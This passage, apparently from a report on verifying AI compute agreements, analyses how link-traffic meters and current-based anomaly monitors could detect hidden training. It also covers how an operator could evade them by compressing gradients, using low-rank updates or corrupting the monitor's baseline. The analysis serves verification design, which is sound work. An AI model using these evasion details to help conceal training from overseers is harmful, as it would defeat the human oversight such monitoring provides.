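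Other systems keep the weights in CPU memory as well. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200. Their software streams each layer's weights to the GPU three times per step: for the forward pass, to recompute activations, and for the backward pass. It sends the gradients back once, and the CPU runs Adam. At 16 bits per number, this moves 6 bytes per parameter to the GPU and 2 back. In one configuration they report, with about 7.6 billion parameters and a 27-second step, the traffic comes to about 61 GB per step.

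An unusual method produces almost the same balance as ZeRO-Offload without sending gradients. Wang, Xie and Wang (2025), in *DistZO2*, fine-tune models using only forward passes. They shift all the weights $\theta$ slightly in a random direction $z$, measure the error $\mathcal{L}$, shift them the opposite way and measure it again:

$$g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}.$$

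Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift. The result $g$ is a single number that measures how quickly the error changes in that direction, and the update moves the weights along $z$ in proportion to $g$. The software brings each block of weights in from the CPU, updates it on the GPU and sends it back. With 16-bit weights, this moves 2 bytes per parameter each way. The method is slow for large models. An earlier version processed at most 37 tokens a second on one A100 with a 175-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues made it about three times as fast by using more GPUs.

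The table compares these kinds of work for a model with $N$ parameters. "In" means towards the accelerator, and "out" means away from it.

| Work | Volume | Direction | Regularity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden optimizer update | $4N$ bytes per step | Half out, half in | Same volume every step | Days to months |
| Cache in host memory | About 70 to 516 KB per cached token | Out when idle, in on reuse | Varies with requests | While the service runs |
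| Cache sent between servers | Similar size per token | Prefill to decode | Bursts of varying size | While the service runs |
| Weights streamed for inference | $2N$ bytes per forward pass | In | Same volume every pass | While the service runs |
| Model loading | $2N$ bytes | In | Once per load | Seconds to minutes |
| Full checkpoint | About $14N$ bytes | Out | Long intervals | Length of a declared run |
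| Weight refresh | $2N$ bytes per refresh | In, on the generators | Follows the training steps | Length of a declared run |
| Declared run with ZeRO-Offload | $4N$ bytes per step | Half out, half in | Same volume every step | Length of a declared run |
| Declared run with ZenFlow | About $2.25N$ bytes per step | 80% out, 20% in | Repeats every four steps | Length of a declared run |
| Declared run with MegaTrain | $8N$ bytes per step | 25% out, 75% in | Same volume every step | Length of a declared run |
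| Declared run with DistZO2 | About $4N$ bytes per step | Half out, half in | Same volume every step | Length of a declared run |

Model loading, weight streaming, checkpoints, weight refreshes and cache transfers between servers send data in one direction, unlike a hidden update. Most traffic from caches held in host memory differs from a hidden update in its irregular timing. Neither direction nor timing distinguishes declared training from hidden training, because ZeRO-Offload produces the same traffic whether or not the operator has declared the run. The meter would correctly detect training, but the verifier would still have to check whether the model size, batch size and run length matched the declaration.

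These differences are easiest to see on a link that carries traffic from only one job. Suppose an accelerator divided its time equally between the example's training run and prefill for MiniMax-M2.5. In a day, it would send out about 40 TB of cache and 1.4 TB of gradients. If both crossed PCIe, the gradients would be less than 4% of the GPU's outgoing byte count. Subtracting the network card's count would remove the cache sent to other servers, but not the cache moved to the server's own CPU memory. The lack of an obvious training pattern is therefore weaker evidence against offloading on a busy link.

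### Why most alarms could be false

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose that a verifier examined 10,000 windows and that 10 of them contained prohibited training. The expected number of true alarms would be $10 \times 0.989 \approx 10$, and the expected number of false ones $9{,}990 \times 0.0306 \approx 306$. The share of real alarms would be

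$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 305.7} \approx 3\%.$$

An inspector would have to investigate about 32 alarms to find one violation. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that all other windows contain permitted work other than training. If the site also ran declared training, a classifier that only recognised training would flag the declared training too.

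Repeated observation can reduce false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 machines are doing prohibited training all the time, and that the verifier investigates a machine only after three flagged windows in a row. If errors were independent, the chance that a machine doing permitted work would be flagged three times in a row would be $0.0306^3$, or about 3 in 100,000. The verifier would expect less than one false alarm and would still catch 97% of the machines doing prohibited training.

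However, errors on one machine are not independent, because the machine may run the same job for hours. In the extreme case, the 3.06% false-alarm rate could come entirely from 3.06% of machines whose permitted jobs always look like training. Waiting for more windows would then remove none of the 306 false alarms.

There is evidence that errors cluster in this way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One wrongly labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed every window of one hidden training run. More readings from the same job would not have corrected either mistake. To estimate how much repetition helps, researchers would have to count errors by job and by machine, not just by window.

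### Checking against declared work

A verifier can check whether a machine is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a chip's work from measurements such as power would be difficult if a state were trying to cheat. They think it could be feasible with temporary access to the operator's code, which would give the verifier correctly labelled examples of the work it must recognise. The verifier would use that access to record a baseline for each permitted job, then later look for departures from it.

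Kimpson tested a version of this idea with a current probe on an H200 GPU, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU idled, ran inference or trained a small model (168 million parameters). Some training runs used one of five disguises.

The check uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that divide the data at random. An unusual window takes few divisions to separate from the rest, so it gets a high score. Kimpson built the forest only from recordings of declared work: idle periods, prefill and decode. He set the alarm threshold so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of decode and idle periods would exceed it. The forest had no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those from every method of disguise.

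When run as a continuous monitor, the detector raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. It detected all 188 scored periods of training that Kimpson had inserted into declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one GPU, but the same rate across 10,000 GPUs would mean about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because the GPU ran inference for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest.

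An alarm of this kind means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which lead to an investigation but don't prove a violation.

The check can fail if the baseline is wrong. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the baseline completely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which a verifier would notice quickly. But when idle periods were left out of the data used to fit the forest and included in the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 periods of training. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working.

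Training mixed into the baseline had a similar effect. When it made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled declared work, and declared work still raised no alarms. A verifier therefore has to witness the recording and make sure only the declared job is running. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training. The training used in these tests must resemble declared work as closely as a hidden run might, because the faulty monitor still recognised more than 99% of windows in which the GPU only trained.

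### What a baseline for link traffic would need

Kimpson measured only current, not communication between chips, so these results don't show that a baseline would work for link traffic. Researchers would have to show that the traffic of declared work is stable enough. Even with current, a short baseline from one day flagged 11% of declared decode in the rest of the same run and 29% on other days. Cache traffic may vary more, because it depends on how many requests arrive, how long they are and which server handles them. A baseline recorded in a quiet week might flag a busy one. The balance between directions and the repetition of equal volumes may be more stable than total traffic, but this would have to be tested on real services over weeks.

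The baseline would also have to distinguish declared training from a different training run. If it includes fine-tuning with ZeRO-Offload, regular exchanges in both directions are normal for that machine. The check would then have to detect that each exchange was ten times too large, that the batch size had changed or that a second run had begun. Kimpson's check ignores the absolute level of current by design, which works for power but would discard the most useful information about traffic. A test on links should keep the number of bytes. It should also include several offloading systems, because merely switching from ZeRO-Offload to ZenFlow would look like a departure from the baseline.

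The link counters would also have to be trustworthy. If their readings were false during both the baseline and the later monitoring, the comparison would prove nothing.

Link traffic has an advantage over electrical current in such a check because a verifier could calculate much of the expected traffic instead of learning it from recordings. If the operator declared the model and kept a log of requests, the verifier could multiply the number of cached tokens moved by the bytes per token. For streamed weights, it could multiply the model's size by the number of forward passes. It could then compare the total with the metered traffic and ask the operator to explain any difference. In the mixed case with 40 TB of cache and 1.4 TB of gradients, the calculation would have to be accurate to within about 3.5% to reveal the gradients, and the verifier would need a way to check the request log.

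## Sending fewer bits per gradient

With 16-bit numbers, an offloaded update moves at least 4 bytes per parameter in each step. If an operator can compress those numbers to far fewer bits without harming the model, there is still one exchange per step, but the traffic might become too small to notice.

Developers compress gradients because slow networks delay training. In a test reported in *1-bit Adam* (2021), 64 GPUs trained BERT-Large, a language model with about 340 million parameters, over a network that delivered about 4 Gb/s. Averaging the gradients took up to 94% of each training step.

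### Fewer bits per number

Quantization rounds each number to one of a small set of evenly spaced values. Jia, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *SDP4Bit*, use a common formula. For a group of numbers whose largest magnitude is $s$, they replace each number $x$ with the $k$-bit integer

$$q = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\,(2^{k-1}-1)\right).$$

With 4 bits, $q$ is a whole number from −7 to 7. The sender transmits $q$ for every entry and $s$ once for the group, and the receiver reverses the calculation. The formula doesn't work with a single bit, so 1-bit systems send only each entry's sign and a shared scale.

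One very large number makes all the others in its group less precise, because the 15 values then have to cover a wider range. Small groups limit this problem but need more scales. In 2023, Rajbhandari and colleagues extended ZeRO into a system called ZeRO++. They reported that quantizing a BERT model's weights in blocks cut the rounding error to a third, and that training another model without blocks failed almost immediately.

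In the worked example, the 140 GB gradient of the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 GB at 4 bits and 8.75 GB at 1 bit, plus a small amount for the scaling factors.

### Fewer numbers

Sparsification sends only the gradient entries with the largest magnitudes, along with their positions so that the receiver can put them in the right places. If the operator in the example sent 1% of the entries, with 2 bytes for each value and 4 bytes for its position, the gradient would take up 4.2 GB.

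The idea became prominent with *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017), which described 99.9% of the gradient exchange as redundant. In tests on images, speech and text, the method compressed gradients by 270 to 600 times without losing accuracy. It shrank the gradient for ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 97 MB to 0.35 MB. But ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model almost 3,000 times as large.

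When the values need only a few bits, most of the remaining data consists of positions. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) shortened the positions by dividing each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 entries and sending the 64 largest from each. Each position within a block takes 12 bits and each value takes 2, which comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or 1.9 GB for the model in the example. A more efficient encoding could in theory reduce each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it took too long to compute.

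Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146, which holds only relative to 32-bit numbers. For the 16-bit gradients in the example, the ratio is 73. A verifier who applied published ratios to 16-bit traffic could therefore underestimate the size of the compressed data by half.

### Error feedback

Both methods discard information at every step. To recover it, the sender can store whatever it left out and add it to the next gradient, a technique known as error feedback. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $C$ is the compression method and $e_t$ is the stored error, which starts at zero, then the sender transmits $c_t$ and updates the error as follows:

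$$c_t = C(g_t + e_{t-1}), \qquad e_t = g_t + e_{t-1} - c_t.$$

For example, suppose one entry of the gradient is 0.4 at every step and the sender can transmit only whole numbers. With plain rounding, the sender would transmit 0 every time, and the corresponding weight would never change. With error feedback, the sender transmits 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 over five steps, which add up to 2, the same total as five entries of 0.4.

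*1-bit Adam* shows why this works in general. If each step changes the weights $x$ by the learning rate $\gamma$ times the transmitted gradient, then after $t$ steps

$$x_t = x_0 - \gamma \sum_{s=1}^{t} g_s + \gamma e_t.$$

With error feedback, each step cancels the previous step's error, so the last term contains only the latest error. Otherwise it would be the sum of the errors from every step, which could keep growing. The latest error stays bounded if the compression always keeps at least a fixed share of its input. The gradients differ slightly from those of an uncompressed run, because the accelerators compute them with slightly different weights. But theoretical work cited in *1-bit Adam* found that simple gradient descent with error feedback converges at the same long-run rate as it does without compression.

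This argument doesn't carry over directly to Adam, because Adam's variance would contain squared errors, which don't cancel. *1-bit Adam* found that BERT-Large learned much more slowly when Adam was combined with ordinary error feedback. The variance settled after about 23,000 steps, so the paper's method trains without compression until then, freezes the variance, and afterwards sends only the signs of the momentum. This matched Adam's results with up to five times less traffic.

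The uncompressed phase limits how much traffic such a method can save. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) assume in *LoCo* that this phase takes up the first 10% of steps, so in the example's 35-day run, a meter would record the full traffic for three and a half days. Their own method avoids this phase and works with ordinary Adam. It stores a moving average of past errors and resets it every 512 or 1,024 steps, because old errors go out of date as the model changes.

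Error feedback also takes up memory, since the sender needs to store one number per parameter. The number takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, or 1 byte in Xie and colleagues' version. This is a serious drawback for someone training on a single GPU with ZeRO-Offload, because it would raise the model state on the GPU from 2 bytes per parameter to 3 or 4.

A large operator would hardly notice the extra memory this takes. The 512 accelerators in the example average their gradients before sending them out, so each one needs to store errors only for its own slice, which takes at most 273 MB. If they compressed the gradients before averaging them, each accelerator would have to store errors for every parameter whose gradient it computed.

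Moving the stored errors to CPU memory would free space on the accelerator but put more data on the link. Lidin and colleagues did this in their 72-billion-parameter run, returning the errors to the GPUs for each compression step. At 16 bits per number, the errors would take up 144 GB, about 70 times the size of the compressed message. The extra traffic between CPU and GPU was acceptable because their goal was to reduce internet traffic. If the update were offloaded to the same server's CPU, moving the errors would defeat the purpose of compression.

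Error feedback is much less useful when the backward pass runs outside, because the data crossing the link is then mainly activations. *Echo* (2026) explains that training produces a new gradient for the same parameters at every step, so the sender can correct an earlier error. Each activation is sent only once, so there is no later transfer in which to correct its error. *Echo* cites an experiment in which error feedback on activations was no better than plain compression. Even if 4 bits per number were enough, sending one activation vector per token per layer would take 1,300 GB per step in the example, almost five times the traffic of an uncompressed offloaded update.

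### The return path

Compressing only the gradients can at most halve the total traffic, because the outside processor also has to send back 140 GB of updated weights. Xie and colleagues combine 4-bit gradients with 16-bit weights. By their formula, this takes 2.5 bytes per parameter instead of 4, though their comparison table lists 2.25.

Sparsifying the gradient doesn't make the returning data sparse. Adam's running averages keep changing a weight even when its latest gradient entry is zero, so nearly every weight changes at every step.

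Quantizing the weights themselves can stop training, because a single update is often smaller than the gap between two rounded values. Jia and colleagues give an example with two weights that start at 1 and −1 and should both reach 0. Each step moves one weight slightly towards 0, but rounding to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 moves it back.

The solution is to send the difference between the new weights and those the accelerators already have. These differences cover a much narrower range than the weights themselves, so 4 bits can represent them more precisely. Rounding errors also don't build up, because each difference is calculated from the weights the accelerators actually hold and therefore includes whatever earlier rounding left out.

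*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reduce the returning data further. In the version of the algorithm that uses a central server, the server sends back only the sign of each weight's change, which takes 1 bit per parameter, and every weight moves by the same amount.

The table applies these options to the example. The last column again assumes 512 accelerators and a step of 8.2 seconds.

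| What crosses | Out | Back | Total per step | Average per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients and weights | 140 GB | 140 GB | 280 GB | 67 MB/s |
| 4-bit gradients, 16-bit weights | 35 GB | 140 GB | 175 GB | 42 MB/s |
| 1-bit gradients, 16-bit weights | 8.75 GB | 140 GB | 149 GB | 35 MB/s |
| 1% of gradient entries, 16-bit weights | 4.2 GB | 140 GB | 144 GB | 34 MB/s |
| 4-bit gradients, 4-bit weight changes | 35 GB | 35 GB | 70 GB | 17 MB/s |
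| 1-bit gradients, 1-bit weight changes | 8.75 GB | 8.75 GB | 17.5 GB | 4 MB/s |
| 1% of gradient entries, 1-bit weight changes | 4.2 GB | 8.75 GB | 13 GB | 3 MB/s |

Once the operator has compressed both directions to 1 bit, sparsifying the gradient saves little more, because the returning data makes up most of the total.

### The cost in model quality

Whether an operator would accept these rates depends on how much worse the model becomes. ZeRO++ provides an early measurement. It cut the traffic between servers from $3M$ to $0.75M$ per step, where $M$ is the size of the 16-bit weights. For the example model, traffic would fall from 420 GB to 105 GB. Sending 8-bit weights for the forward pass saved $0.5M$, and sending 4-bit gradients saved $0.75M$. Keeping a full copy of the weights in each server for the backward pass saved the remaining $M$. This uses more memory instead of sending fewer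 bits per value.

Rajbhandari and colleagues tested the effect on a GPT model with 350 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. They describe the final loss (the average prediction error) as 1% higher than without compression, but the losses they list differ by about 2%. The difference disappeared when they left the gradients uncompressed, so the 4-bit gradients, which they sent without error feedback, were responsible.

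Later 4-bit methods did better on larger models. Jia and colleagues trained GPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, sending weight differences in 4 bits and gradients in 4 bits between servers and 8 bits within them. Before quantizing the gradients, they applied a transform that spreads unusually large values across their neighbours. They report a negligible effect on the loss. Xie and colleagues compared their 4-bit gradients with 16-bit ones on 12 benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 averaged 39.70% with 4 bits and 39.75% with 16, and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral averaged 62.74% with 4 bits and 62.71% with 16.

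Sending gradients at four bits therefore seems to do little harm to training at a scale of several billion parameters. A verifier should expect that a competent operator could reduce the traffic in the example to about 17 MB/s per accelerator with almost no downside.

The evidence on heavier compression is less consistent. In Peng and colleagues' method, DeMo, each GPU keeps its own momentum and divides it into blocks. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use, to each block and sends only the largest resulting numbers. It then subtracts what it sent from the momentum, so the momentum also stores the compression error without using extra memory.

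Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the larger model, one DeMo setting reduced the data each GPU sent per step from 2,417 MB to 55 MB, a factor of 44. The model trained with DeMo scored slightly higher than the one trained without compression on all three benchmarks, including 47% against 43% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. However, the uncompressed runs used recommended learning rates not tuned for this comparison, which may have favoured DeMo.

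A separate test of DeMo was less favourable. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The loss was 2.69 without compression and 2.83 with DeMo, a substantial difference at this scale. Their runs were much shorter than those of Peng and colleagues, but it is unclear whether that explains the disagreement.

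DeMo has also been used to train a 40-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues found that a checkpoint from this run scored 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would score 25%. The much smaller Llama 2 7B scored 42%. But the two models were trained on different data, so the poor result may be unrelated to compression.

Sarfi and colleagues' own method, SparseLoCo, combines sparsification with DiLoCo, in which copies of a model train separately for several steps between exchanges, so it compresses the combined changes from many steps rather than a single gradient. When it sent about 3% of the entries as 2-bit values, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.70, almost the same as without compression. The loss rose to 2.79 when it sent only 0.8%. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training.

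Quality can also drop suddenly. Sarfi and colleagues found no difference between 2-bit and 32-bit values, but with 1-bit values the loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79. They quantized only the largest entries, so this doesn't prove that sending the sign of every entry would fail, and *1-bit Adam* succeeded with signs. But it does show that an operator can't assume each further cut in bits will reduce quality only slightly.

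The largest test of SparseLoCo is Lidin and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter run on 1.1 trillion tokens. The model has 80 layers of width 8,192, the same as the one in the example. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above two conventionally trained models of similar size, K2 (65.5%) and Llama 2 70B (65.6%). On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, below their 82.9% and 84.3%. The three models were trained on different data and different amounts of it, and no one trained an uncompressed version for comparison. Several of the researchers also developed SparseLoCo, so the test isn't independent. It does show that training with very heavy compression can produce a capable model of this size.

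None of these results directly supports sending 1 bit each way at every step for a 70-billion-parameter model. A verifier can therefore use the table's 4 MB/s as a cautious estimate of how low the traffic might fall, but no one has shown that an operator could reach it without harming the model.

### Compressed updates on a meter

At 4 MB/s, each accelerator would still exchange about 360 GB a day with outside processors. A running total of bytes would easily reveal this traffic on an otherwise quiet link. Sampling would be less reliable. A 20-millisecond NVML reading would be about as likely as before to overlap a transfer, because the window is much longer than the burst in either case. But a reading that covered a whole 1-bit transfer would show less than 1 GB/s instead of 14.

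Compression doesn't change when the exchanges happen. They also stay nearly equal in volume, because quantization uses a fixed number of bits and methods like SparseLoCo send a fixed number of entries from each block. A verifier could therefore look for the same 8.2-second rhythm, although other traffic would hide the smaller exchanges more easily.

That is a serious problem on a busy link. The accelerator in the earlier case, which divided its time between training and inference, sent out 40 TB of cache and 1.4 TB of gradients a day. With 1-bit gradients, the 1.4 TB would fall to about 90 GB. To notice the gradients, the verifier would have to predict the cache traffic to within about 0.2%, instead of 3.5%.

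The balance between incoming and outgoing traffic would also become less informative if the operator compressed only the gradients. With 1-bit gradients and 16-bit weights, the accelerators would receive 16 times as many bytes as they sent. An inference server that streams its weights from CPU memory has similarly lopsided traffic, but the accelerators in the example would still send 8.75 GB per step. A verifier should therefore check the volume in the direction with less traffic, not only the balance.

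Compression would also mislead a verifier estimating the model's size. Dividing 8.75 GB by 2 bytes per parameter gives 4.4 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. But the verifier could catch the mistake from the length of the step. A model with 4.4 billion parameters would need about 64 million tokens per batch to keep 512 accelerators busy for 8.2 seconds. With the usual 20 tokens of training text per parameter, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 3 million tokens for such a model. A mismatch this large would suggest that the operator was either wasting most of its computation or compressing the gradients of a larger model.

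Compressing the data also gives the accelerator extra work, because it has to add the stored errors, round or rank the numbers, and save the new errors. In a ZeRO++ test on 64 GPUs, an 18-billion-parameter model trained at 36 trillion operations per second per GPU with specially written compression code, but only 20 trillion with standard code. In the example, though, each accelerator would compress only 137 million numbers per step. A current GPU could do this in a few milliseconds, which is probably too short to show up in readings taken once a second.

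A better clue might be that the operator is compressing this traffic at all. *Pier* (2025) reports that compression in practice cuts training time by 10% to 20% when the model's quality has to stay the same, and it does so by relieving congested links. Even uncompressed, the offloaded update in the example would use little of a PCIe 5.0 link's capacity. On the faster NVLink-C2C, Lian and colleagues found that shrinking the numbers can take more time than it saves. An operator who compressed this traffic to 1 bit would save almost no time and might end up with a worse model, so a verifier could reasonably ask for an explanation.

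## Low-rank gradients and low-rank updates

Low-rank methods use patterns across a whole gradient matrix, whereas quantization and sparsification treat the gradient as a list of separate numbers. This sometimes lets low-rank methods send far less data. When an operator is adapting an existing model, they can cut the traffic of an offloaded update to less than a hundredth of its original volume, often without harming the model. For pretraining a new model, researchers have demonstrated savings closer to a factor of four.

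### What rank means

Most of a language model's parameters belong to weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. A matrix has rank $r$ if $r$ rows are enough to build all its other rows by scaling and adding. An $m$ by $n$ matrix of rank $r$ is the product of two thin matrices, one of size $m$ by $r$ and the other $r$ by $n$. Together they contain

$$r(m+n) \text{ numbers instead of } mn.$$

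An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million entries. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together have 262,144 entries, or 0.39% as many.

The gradient of a weight matrix has the same shape as the matrix. Each token in the batch contributes a matrix of rank 1, so the gradient from 16 tokens has a rank of at most 16. A pretraining batch of 4 million tokens is too large for the token count to limit the rank, and a low-rank version of its gradient is usually only an approximation. The approximation is good if a few directions account for most of the gradient. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradients approach low rank during training in certain simplified networks. Only experiments can show how low the rank can be for a real language model.

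### PowerSGD: approximating each gradient

Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), in *PowerSGD*, compress the gradients that GPUs exchange in data-parallel training. For each weight matrix, a GPU has its own gradient $M$ and a thin matrix $Q$ left over from the previous step. The method works as follows:

1. Each GPU multiplies $M$ by $Q$ to get another thin matrix, $P$, and the GPUs average their versions of $P$.
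2. Each GPU adjusts the columns of $P$ so that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
3. Each GPU multiplies the transpose of $M$ by $P$ to get a new $Q$, and the GPUs average that too.
4. The product $PQ^\top$ serves as the gradient. Each GPU adds whatever the approximation missed to its next gradient (error feedback).

Each GPU first runs the forward and backward passes and computes its full gradient. Only $P$ and $Q$ then cross the link, a total of $r(m+n)$ numbers per matrix.

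The best possible approximation would require a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which a matrix is largest. In one test, an SVD of the gradients took 673 milliseconds, while a round of PowerSGD took 105 milliseconds, including communication among 16 GPUs. Reusing $Q$ made PowerSGD about as accurate as SVD.

For an image classifier, rank 2 cut the data sent in each pass through the training set from 1,023 MB to 8 MB, with no loss of accuracy. For a small language model, rank 4 cut it from 7,730 MB to 64 MB. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, stayed at 91 with rank 4 but rose to 102 with rank 1.

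These results are weak evidence that a 70-billion-parameter model would see the same savings. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Vogels and colleagues trained them with a simpler optimizer than Adam. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) also argues that reusing $Q$ assumes the gradient's main directions change slowly, and that the method can fail to converge when they don't.

Adam also limits how much PowerSGD could save in offloading. An outside processor could rebuild the approximate gradient and run Adam on it, but Adam scales every entry separately, so the resulting weight changes generally have full rank. Only the gradients would be compressed, so total traffic would fall by half at most, as with other gradient-only methods. PowerSGD would have more effect on the traffic between accelerators, because they could average the thin matrices instead of full gradients. A verifier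 would then have much less of that traffic from which to recognise training.

### GaLore: running the optimizer in a subspace

GaLore shrinks both directions by running Adam on the compressed gradient. *Fira* (2024), which proposes an improvement to GaLore, writes its update as

$$R_t = P_t^\top G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, P_t\, \psi_t(R_t).$$

The accelerator computes the full gradient $G_t$, then multiplies it by $P_t^\top$ to get $R_t$, which keeps only the part of the gradient in a subspace spanned by $r$ chosen directions. Adam ($\psi_t$) runs on $R_t$, which has $r$ rows instead of $m$, so its running averages take up less memory. $P_t$ then expands the result into a change to the full weight matrix, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$.

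Every 200 steps, the software uses an SVD of the latest full gradient to choose new directions. Changes made in different subspaces add up, so the total change can have full rank even though each step's change doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues designed GaLore to make offloading unnecessary. With 8-bit optimizer state and small batches, training a 7-billion-parameter model took 22 GB of memory, which fits on a single consumer GPU. If an operator still ran the Adam calculation on an outside processor, the chip would send $R_t$ and receive a result of the same size, so $rn$ numbers would cross the link in each direction. The full gradient would cross only if the outside processor also chose the new directions. In the example, that would add a 140 GB transfer about every 27 minutes.

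GaLore discards the part of the gradient outside the current subspace, and *Fira* attributes GaLore's weaker performance to this. Training at a lower rank also takes more steps. In a test on a model with 130 million parameters, 80,000 steps at rank 128 gave a lower loss than 20,000 steps at rank 512. If $R_t$ had crossed a link, both runs would have sent the same total amount of data, but at the same batch size the low-rank run would have used four times the computation.

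### LoRA: training a small addition

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, which together form the adapter. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, stresses this difference: GaLore updates the full weight matrix, but LoRA freezes it.

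The accelerator runs the forward pass with the combined weights. In the backward pass, it carries the error back through the frozen weights but computes gradients only for the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, calculates that this takes slightly more than two-thirds as much computation as full training. If the update ran outside the accelerator, the accelerator would send out $r(m+n)$ gradient values per matrix and receive the same number of new weights.

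The drawback is limited capacity. However long training lasts, the total change to each matrix has a rank of at most $r$.

LoRA also removes most of the reason to offload. If the example's 70 billion parameters are treated as 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, a rank-16 adapter has about 273 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, its model state takes up 4.4 GB, compared with 1,120 GB for the full model. The accelerators could easily run this update, so no training data would have to cross to an outside processor. A verifier who saw no exchange could therefore rule out an ordinary offloaded update but not LoRA training.

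### LSP-Offload: projecting gradients for the CPU

In *Practical Offloading for Fine-Tuning LLM on Commodity GPU via Learned Sparse Projectors*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar projection to offloading to make it faster. They calculated that ZeRO-Offload, for a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU, would spend 0.93 seconds per step on transfers and 1.92 seconds on the CPU update. In their measurements, ZeRO-Offload's steps took 1.9 to 4.3 times as long as the GPU's own computation.

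Their system, LSP-Offload, uses two projection matrices, $P$ and $Q$, for each weight matrix:

1. The GPU runs both passes and compresses each gradient $G$ into $P^\top G Q$, a square matrix with $d$ rows and columns.
2. The CPU runs Adam on this smaller matrix and returns an update of the same size.
3. The GPU expands the update and applies it to the full weights.

Each row of $P$ and $Q$ has only a few nonzero entries, typically 4 or 8, so the projections need little GPU memory even when $d$ is large. The software fits the projections to sample gradients, checks their error periodically (every 1,000 steps in some tests), and fits new ones if the error is too large.

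The traffic per matrix falls from $mn$ numbers to $d^2$ in each direction. Chen and colleagues recommend setting $d$ to half the width of the matrix, which cuts the traffic to a quarter. They measured time rather than bytes, but by this arithmetic, ZeRO-Offload's 28 GB per step for a 7-billion-parameter model would fall to 7 GB.

With smaller values of $d$, training was slower than it would have been entirely on the GPU, by 10.6% at $d = 256$ and 16.7% at $d = 512$. LSP-Offload took 33% to 62.5% less time than ZeRO-Offload to reach the same quality. On a laptop, for example, a model with 774 million parameters reached a given perplexity in 2 hours instead of 4.5.

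A 6.7-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned with LSP-Offload scored 66.4% after 15 hours, close to the 66.7% it scored after 30 hours with ZeRO-Offload. Chen and colleagues simulated those hours by training on a larger GPU and combining the results with measured step times. They didn't test pretraining.

The traffic still has the main features of an offloaded update. The same volume crosses at every step, half in each direction, as long as $d$ is fixed. Steps are also shorter, by about half in one coding test, so the average data rate falls less than the volume does. With a quarter of the data and half the step time, the rate would be half of ZeRO-Offload's. But LSP-Offload sends one layer's gradient while another layer's update returns, so a verifier may not see separate outgoing and incoming bursts.

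### How well low-rank training works in pretraining

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes with each method. The table shows the models' perplexities. Within each column, GaLore and LoRA used the same rank.

| | 60 million parameters | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| GaLore | 34.88 | 25.36 | 18.95 | 15.64 |
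| LoRA | 34.99 | 33.92 | 25.58 | 19.21 |
| Rank as a share of model width | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

GaLore came close to full training at every size, but only at ranks far above 16. If a matrix has width 8,192 and the rank is a quarter of that, 2,048, the projected gradient still has 16.8 million entries, a quarter of the original number. In the example, that would mean sending 70 GB per step, the same as sending gradients and weight changes at 4 bits.

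LoRA did much worse than GaLore at the largest size, even though its rank was a quarter of the model's width. At that rank, the adapter for a square matrix has half as many parameters as the matrix, so offloading LoRA updates would have meant sending twice as much data as with GaLore.

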